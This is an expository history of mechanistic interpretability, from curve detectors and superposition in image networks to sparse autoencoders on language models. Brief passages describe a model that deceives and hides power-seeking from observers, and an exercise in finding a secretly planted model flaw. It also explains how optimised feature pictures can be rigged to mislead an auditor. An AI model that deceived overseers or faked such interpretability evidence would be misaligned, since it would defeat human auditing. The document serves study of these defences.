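The program did worst in the first layer, where it had no good colour or texture label for most of what the units detected. It could only find concepts that people had marked. The method was therefore still limited by what people could see, but they outlined the objects beforehand, so they could not be swayed by how convincing an explanation looked.

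Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. They did this by rotating a layer, which replaces its units with combinations of them. Suppose one unit responds to dogs with activation u and another to lamps with activation v. A rotation can replace them with (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. A dog (u = 1, v = 0) then gives 0.71 and −0.71, and a lamp (u = 0, v = 1) gives 0.71 and 0.71. The network loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation, but the first new unit responds equally to dogs and lamps. An earlier study had found random combinations just as meaningful as single units. If this were generally true, rotating a layer would leave the number of detectors about the same. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of the fifth layer, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

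Training had evidently aligned many units with things people have names for. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported a weaker version of this finding from their own experience. Random combinations of units often seemed meaningful, but less often than single units did.

DARPA's explainable AI programme helped to fund the follow-up paper on image networks, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), although the group had already published the original method.

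### Ten curve detectors

Researchers can know that a unit detects dogs without knowing how it does so. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed to find out by studying circuits. A circuit is a group of units, along with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The essay opened a series of articles, mainly by researchers at OpenAI, about InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It made three claims, which its writers called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

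Many researchers doubted even the first claim. Some thought image networks responded mainly to texture, or to patterns that people cannot see. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore chose a modest test case, a family of ten units in an early layer that seemed to detect curves at different angles. Researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. A program can also draw any number of curves, and the units are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to the pixels.

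*Zoom In* lists seven lines of evidence that these units detect curves. The right-hand column is an assessment of how much each depends on human sight.

| Evidence | Result | Role of human sight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised images show curves | Someone has to recognise the curve |
| Photographs from the dataset | The strongest responses are to curves at the expected angle | Someone has to recognise the curve |
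| Drawn curves | Units respond near their own angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | None in the scoring, since the program knows what it drew |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's response fades, the next unit's grows | Little, since the angles and responses are numbers |
| Weights leading into the units | The weights form a curve-detecting procedure | Someone has to interpret the pattern and know what the earlier units detect |
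| Weights leading out of the units | Later units that detect circles and spirals use them | Someone has to identify the later units |
| Handwritten weights | A hand-built replacement responds much as the originals do | None in the comparison of responses |

Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly unit 3b:379 had responded to them, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images without curves, and curves facing the wrong way. The unit's activations separated the groups cleanly. But after looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there.

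The photographs also showed how easy it was to mislabel a unit. Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks. To check that it was responding to a clock's curve and not to clocks as such, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight. For adjacent layers, these products are the exact contributions to the unit's total before ReLU. They then made pictures of these contributions, which showed curves.

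The unit was active in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations were weak. Clear curves are also rare in photographs, so Cammarata and colleagues measured how much of the unit's total activity came from curves. Suppose 100 images without curves each produce an activation of 1, and two images with curves each produce 60. The curves make up about 2% of the images but produce 120 of a total activation of 220, or 55%. For 3b:379, the measured share for curves and imperfect curves together was also 55%. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, given the faint curves Cammarata had missed, but 45% is a lot to explain that way.

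Drawn curves gave stronger evidence because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and brightness made little difference. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since tiny changes in angle or curvature could cause large changes in activation.

### Reading and rewriting the weights

In this circuit, a curve detector takes input from less precise curve detectors in the previous layer. It has positive weights from those with a similar orientation, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Suppose these weights are 2 and −1 at each of three points along an arc. If an arc in the right orientation produces an activation of 3 in the similarly oriented detectors at every point, it contributes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. If an upside-down arc produces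 the same activation in the oppositely oriented detectors, it contributes 3 × 3 × (−1) = −9, which ReLU turns into zero.

Researchers can read weights this way only if they have labeled the earlier units correctly, and those labels need checking too. In image networks, they can continue these checks back to the first layer, where they can display the weights as pictures. The layout of a convolutional network also helped, because the weights between two units form a small grid, and in this case the grid contained the shape of a curve.

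Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then set weights by hand to follow the procedure they thought they had found. They tested the hand-built units on drawn curves of many sizes and angles, and the responses approximated those of the original units. If they had misunderstood the procedure, the hand-built units could easily have failed, so this is a much more demanding test than finding a convincing picture. It does not rule out smaller influences, and *Zoom In* acknowledges many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

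Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family, but it took months. GoogLeNet has roughly seven thousand units, which raises the question of whether such detailed work could cover the whole network. They answered that researchers can usually see a family's main function at a glance, and that the detailed work only confirms and refines it. Later experiments on how well people read these pictures are directly relevant to that claim.

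The evidence that other networks contain the same circuits was weaker. Olah and colleagues had also seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but they called their evidence for the general claim anecdotal.

### Units with several meanings

Many units could not be described with a single label. One in InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers and shiny bodywork separately, so it seems to respond to cats and cars as distinct things rather than to a subtle quality they share. Olah and colleagues called such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which makes it very difficult to interpret.

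"Zoom In" (2020) gave a clue to why some units respond to several unrelated things. One unit detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The network then spread this information over several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. The paper called this superposition and suggested that it let the network store more features than it had units.

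Suppose a network has four units. They form six different pairs, so they can represent six things if each thing switches on its own pair. A dog might switch on units 1 and 2, a car units 3 and 4, a lamp units 1 and 3, and a boat units 2 and 4. Each is easy to identify on its own, but a photograph of a dog and a car switches on the same four units as a photograph of a lamp and a boat. The arrangement works well only if few of these things appear together.

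*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic units as a significant barrier to the original project. It applies sparse autoencoders, a tool from research on language models, to the same network.

In 2021 a group at OpenAI that included several of the same researchers studied CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They reported units that responded to very different images because the images shared a concept. A single unit could respond to photographs of a famous person, drawings of that person and images of the person's written name. Another responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers compared these units with cells in the human brain that respond to one person in several forms.

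A face and a written name look nothing alike, so a viewer has to know who the person is to see that a unit that responds to both has a single subject. A viewer who had never heard of Spider-Man might think the spider unit responds to unrelated things, like the unit for cats and cars. The same model could also mistake an apple with an "iPod" label stuck on it for an iPod.

### The name "mechanistic interpretability"

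According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits articles. He has confirmed more than once that he wanted the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were then attracting growing scepticism. In a note on contributions, *Zoom In* credits Olah with first trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

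The contrast was partly about standards of evidence. Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had no agreed way to evaluate their results. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, but both tend to measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as biologists study an organism, and to make falsifiable claims about small parts of it. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

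The new name reflected a real difference from heatmaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach novel within computer vision, but language researchers had already been altering hidden units to test what those units did. The circuits researchers still relied on pictures to label the units, and other groups soon tested how much people could learn from those pictures.

### Predicting a unit's response

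Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the question with a task that had a right answer. Participants saw images that strongly excited one filter of InceptionV1, alongside images that did the opposite. These were either ordinary photographs or pictures optimised by the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then chose which of two new photographs excited the filter more, so guessing would be right half the time.

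| Images shown as a guide | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% |
| Optimised pictures | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |
| A single optimised picture | 65% |
| A single photograph | 73% |

The first three rows come from an experiment with 10 people and the last two from one with 23. The optimised pictures clearly helped people, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople. Results were only slightly better for units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures than for random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

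The experiment may favour photographs somewhat, because the new images were photographs too. It also counts a prediction as correct whatever the reason behind it. If the photographs that most strongly activate a curve detector are mostly of clocks, someone who notices this will choose a clock and be right without understanding that the unit detects curves. Optimised pictures are meant to prevent that mistake. A fairer test of their main advantage would use clocks without visible curves, or curves in unusual places.

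Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the game with nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, about 76,000 of which passed quality checks. They had some reason to expect newer networks to do better. A larger network has more units, so it might be less likely to store several features in one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

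The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and were trained on anywhere from about a million images to 400 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as a guide, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and did slightly worse on the newest designs than on the oldest. Photographs again helped people more than optimised pictures did for every network where the researchers compared the two.

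The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme photographs. Even at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, performance dropped sharply when people had photographs as a guide and fell almost to chance when they had optimised pictures. People had learned what activated a unit most strongly, but could say little about its ordinary behaviour.

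These results are evidence against the claim that researchers can understand most units at a glance, but weaker evidence against the study of circuits. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed one feature per unit, whereas superposition may spread many features over several units. Researchers had also developed the standard settings for optimised pictures on GoogLeNet, so those settings could make it look better than newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues automatically adjusted the most important settings to reduce this problem, but could not revisit all of them.

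### Pictures that can be made to lie

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can choose what its optimised pictures show. They started with a unit that responds to feathers, F, and another that responds to doughnuts, D. They also trained a small classifier, E, that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimisation process. This is an easy task because the process begins with random noise and never produces anything like a photograph. They combined the three in a new unit, which in effect computes

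A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large number. The table uses k = 100 and made-up activations.

| Input | D | F | E | First term | Second term | New unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised picture of a doughnut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Geirhos and colleagues made a unit that detects feathers in photographs but whose optimised picture shows a doughnut. When they gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 a wrong picture in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different construction, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy. Such pictures could therefore mislead an inspector who relied on them to audit a company's model.

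Few networks contain deliberate tricks like these, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If the optimised picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that photographs with the same label scored 1 and photographs with different labels scored 0. In about the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised pictures scored close to 0, so the activations for a cat picture resembled those for cat photographs about as little as those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

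They concluded that such pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. This is a serious problem for the pictures of whole labels that they tested. They chose the last layer because everyone knows what its units should detect. The result therefore does not directly show that pictures of early units, such as the curve detectors, are misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the peak of a unit's response reveals very little about the rest of it. Suppose one unit's activation equals the brightness of a single pixel, x, and another's equals x¹⁰, with x between 0 and 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their optimised pictures are identical. At x = 0.8, the first gives 0.8 and the second only about 0.11. Someone who knew only the extremes could not tell whether the response at 0.8 was nearer the top or the bottom. The proof covers neural networks in general and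 much simpler functions. It limits what the pictures can guarantee, but they may still be a good guide to many real units.

They advised using optimised pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and combining them with other evidence. Defenders of the pictures had already said something similar. *Feature Visualization* conceded that the method alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and the curve researchers had used six other kinds of evidence. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk given a few months before Geirhos and colleagues' paper, Olah (2023) compared the weights to a program and said the pictures were "just variable names". A picture of a car is easier to remember than a unit's number and provides some evidence of what the unit does, but being confident requires investigating the unit as thoroughly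 as the curve detectors.

This is a good defence of the work on curves, where the researchers tested the names in several independent ways. It is less convincing for the thousands of units that nobody has examined as closely. Renaming a unit doesn't change how the network runs, just as renaming a variable doesn't change how a program runs, but a wrong name may badly mislead someone trying to understand the network, especially if she uses it to interpret the next layer.

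## 2021 to 2026: the move to language models and what remains in vision

Several of the researchers who had studied the curve detectors turned to language in 2021, after leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, a new company that develops language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained why in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021). Models such as GPT-3 were coming into wide use and could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, so developers and users kept discovering new behaviours, some harmful, years after training. The Circuits articles had tried to reverse-engineer an image classifier, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for language models.

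Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the same move in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He dates the vision era of mechanistic interpretability to 2014–2020, and says that Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company and focused it on language models. He worries that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power. Watching its behaviour would not reliably reveal this, because a deceptive model would hide it. Researchers have little chance to study such a problem in an image classifier that can only return one of 1,000 labels.

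Amodei also expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations, so safety was not the only motive. Both motives are hard to separate from the success of the models. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many researchers changed fields as excitement grew over GPT-3 and its successors, much as AlexNet's success had drawn researchers to image networks.

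### Tables of words

Some methods that had worked on image networks did not carry over to Transformers. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate this list, replacing each number with a mixture of several, and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model does, so there is no particular reason for a single number in the list to mean anything. Individual units in image networks had been easier to interpret, and Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer of AlexNet made its units less interpretable.

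Elhage and colleagues started with attention-only models of at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96. In models this small, they could multiply the weights along a path from an input token to an output token and print the result as a table of words. A model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds rules that involve an earlier word. For example, if "bark" has already appeared and the current word is "the", the model might raise the probability of "dog".

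These tables let people read the weights of small Transformers, as printed filters had let them read the first layer of image networks. This worked in both cases because people could understand what the weights connected.

The two-layer models developed what Elhage and colleagues called induction heads. If a story mentions "Colin Baker" and later reaches the word "Colin" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Colin" and raises the probability of the token that followed it, "Baker". A person can describe this algorithm in a sentence, without a picture. But Elhage and colleagues had much less success with the other main type of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains most of a Transformer's units. They called this a major weakness of their work.

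### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language, unlike in vision, the study of circuits continued work that others had been doing for about five years. The newcomers to this work often came from outside language research or outside machine learning, and many came because they believed that language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many established language researchers did not know about the newcomers' work.

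When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, some established researchers complained that they were reinventing existing work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that one paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years.

The dispute over activation patching shows why "mechanistic" became hard to define. In this technique, a researcher runs a model on one sentence, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the model processes another sentence. If activations from "The dogs behind the fence" make the model continue "The dog behind the fence" with "bark" instead of "barks", they probably carry the information that the subject is plural. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020.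 He classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper.

The newcomers had an advantage in funding and recruitment. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. From 2021, a training programme called MATS brought in people with no background in machine learning. Many established language researchers eventually called their own work "mechanistic" too.

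Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by their lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, so the division partly results from their method. They attribute concern about catastrophic risk mainly to the newcomers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) are less careful about motives when they summarize this account in *Unboxing the Black Box*, writing that both communities shared the goal of AI safety.

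Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also list 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023. Only the first, the introduction of circuits in InceptionV1, concerns an image model. The list reflects what the two reviewers considered important, not how many people worked on each kind of model. Their search of one academic database found 23 papers from 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" and 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence". The database leaves out blogs and forums, and neither count separates work on images from work on text. Still, the gap indicates that most research on explanation was not part of the move from circuits in vision to circuits in language.

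### The interpretability illusion

Researchers usually began studying a unit in a language model as they had with images, by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what those inputs have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can be badly misleading. They studied BERT, a Transformer that turns a sentence into lists of numbers for use in other tasks, and treated each of the 768 numbers that represent a whole sentence in its last layer as a neuron.

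Neuron 221 responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences in different datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, its top sentences asked about the meaning of particular songs. Taken alone, these suggest that the neuron detected song titles, or perhaps that form of question. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

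To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or a random sample. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it was a random sample.

| Sentences in the set | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
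|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns the annotators found were therefore real properties of the sentences. But it would be a mistake to take any one pattern as the meaning of a neuron, because each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, as one would expect if individual neurons in this part of a Transformer have no special status.

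Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to where BERT places sentences in its embedding space. Sentences about similar things end up close together, and each collection occupies its own region. For example, a neuron's highest activations might be 3.1 in one collection, for questions about songs, and 3.0 in another, for sentences with dates. Each list of top sentences will look coherent because its sentences are close together in the space, even though the neuron responds almost equally to songs and dates.

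Some neurons did have a more general relationship with particular words. For instance, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Such a steady rise or fall occurred for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in one Wikipedia collection, but for only about 7% in both.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. The illusion resembles the problem with the curve detector whose most strongly activating photographs were mostly of clocks. Cammarata and colleagues could test that detector by drawing curves that were not part of a clock. The illusion is harder to rule out in text because nobody can write a sentence that contains only one concept.

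### From single units to features

If networks store concepts in superposition, as patterns across many units, researchers should look for the patterns. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on the activations of a Transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 units. If x is the list of those 512 activations, the autoencoder rewrites it as

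x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the units, fᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Each pair of fᵢ and dᵢ is a feature. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, much like Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of photographs.

A small example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose a layer has four units, and dogs always produce the activations (2, 2, 0, 0). If the autoencoder used one feature for each unit, it would need two features with a strength of 2 each, for a total of 4. It could instead use a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and a strength of about 2.8. Both reproduce the activations, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training favours a feature for dogs over features for the separate units.

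Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features and mostly studied one with 4,096. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also to address units with several meanings.

One of the 4,096 features, A/1/3450, responded to text in Arabic script, including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Bricken and colleagues tested this with a program that scored how likely each token was to belong to Arabic script, rather than relying on reading the feature's top passages. The program could do this because Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98%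 when its activation was above 5.

The feature also missed some Arabic, often failing to respond to the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different feature responded instead. No single unit responded to Arabic as the feature did. Only one of the 512 units had any Arabic among the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, and it appeared in just one of them.

Next, they tested whether the model used the feature. They subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations as the model processed a text, then compared its predictions with the original ones. Without the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use. In another test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and fixed the feature at the highest value they had observed. They reported that the resulting text fitted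 their interpretation of the feature. Finally, they trained a second Transformer from a different random start and found a similar feature, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

This is far stronger evidence than a list of passages that look alike. An autoencoder learns only from activations, so it could find patterns in the text that the model never uses, but the interventions make that unlikely here. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged, however, that they had picked features that were easy to check. They had to analyse most features in other ways, because a topic such as fantasy games can't be identified by a range of characters. They also looked for a metric that would show whether an autoencoder was working but found no satisfactory one, so they relied partly on inspecting features manually to judge whether they seemed interpretable.

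### Labels for millions of features

Anthropic researchers next applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in work they first published in 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) reports autoencoders with up to 34 million features. A person spending one minute on each would need nearly 300 years of full-time work, so researchers have another model read the passages that activate a feature and write its label. Amodei calls this practice autointerpretability.

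*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), a paper on units in BERT, objects to this practice because GPT-4's explanation of a unit rests on the prediction of a second model that is itself a black box. The objection matters less if someone tests the label, for example by asking people to use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, as Borowski and colleagues did with photographs and image units. But a label can pass such a test on the passages that activate the feature most strongly and still describe the rest poorly.

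Anthropic reported that the best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages, and that features of this kind also responded to images. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, praised the work but objected to the name of its Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to the post, the feature has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time it is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Amplifying the feature shows what a very high activation does, so it doesn't answer an objection about low ones. Geirhos and colleagues had proved much the same point about image units.

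Even correct labels for every feature would not explain how the model combines them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that only predict the model's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, "it compares the inputs in pairs" correctly predicts every output of the 1986 symmetry network, but the network added up the inputs with weights in the ratio 1:2:4.

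Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. They call the assumption that people can do so a conjecture. Researchers who judged heatmaps by eye assumed that networks used the same evidence as people. The conjecture still depends on what people can understand, but it is weaker, since an algorithm can be unlike anything a person would do and still be understandable, as the symmetry network's was.

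It is also uncertain whether interpretability research will achieve the safety aims that helped move it to language models. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that other methods miss. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people in the AI safety community already question the value of the research, and that some funding could disappear if that view prevailed.

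### Image models after the move

Researchers have tried sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1, and other methods from language have also reached vision. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka mention activation patching on a model that answers questions about pictures, and a version of the "logit lens" for models that generate images from text. The original logit lens translates a language model's intermediate activations into words.

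Images still have advantages as a test bed. A program can draw curves at any angle to test a curve detector, whereas the check on the Arabic feature worked only because the script has its own characters. But results on InceptionV1, an image classifier, may not carry over to the models that safety researchers worry about, which hold conversations and write programs. Elhage and colleagues said that attention heads posed problems the earlier circuits work had not faced.

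The difference in design has shrunk since then, because many image models are now Transformers too. A vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining image models, says that Grad-CAM-style heatmap methods no longer suit such models, which lack the convolutional layers those methods rely on. Researchers first combined the attention weights of all the layers into a map, then found that attention alone could mislead and added gradients. Language researchers had a similar debate about attention in 2019.

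Heatmaps remain one of the survey's four main families of methods. Medicine is still one of their main uses, and Nguyen and colleagues report mixed results in it. For glaucoma, an eye disease, heatmaps differed considerably from the regions specialists had marked. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and other common methods often failed tests of whether their maps were reproducible or whether the maps changed when the network's weights did. Attention-based maps for collapsed lungs matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM's maps did, and doctors rated them more highly.

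The last result illustrates a standard that survived the criticism of heatmaps. If a network relied on the chest drain, doctors who wanted the map to show the disease could give a poor rating to a map that accurately showed this, even though it would have shown them the problem with the network. The survey lists the ease of viewing heatmaps as an advantage and the risk of reading too much into them as a limitation.

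Two other families of methods in the survey build the explanation into the model. Prototype methods explain a prediction by comparing the image with typical examples learned from the training data. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that people have chosen, then use only those to predict the label.

Suppose such a model gives an X-ray 0.9 for "fluid around the lung" and 0.2 for "enlarged heart", and calculates the heart failure score as 0.5 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, or 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53. A doctor who sees no fluid can change the first value to 0, which lowers the score to 0.08, whereas with a heatmap she could only see that the heatmap highlighted the lung.

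The original concept bottleneck models needed people to label every concept in a large set of images, and forcing all the information through a few concepts could lower accuracy. Some newer versions avoid the labelling by using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A researcher types a list of concepts, and CLIP measures how well each one matches the image. Vision researchers who use this method also rely on words and a second model to supply the meaning, as language researchers do with automatic labels.

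A named concept can mislead in the same way as a named unit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study which found that concept bottleneck models sometimes rely on shortcuts in the data instead of using the concepts as intended. In the example above, the value for "fluid around the lung" might depend on the type of scanner. The doctor could still change the value and the score would fall, because the second step would work as described, but she would be wrong about what the model had detected in the X-ray.
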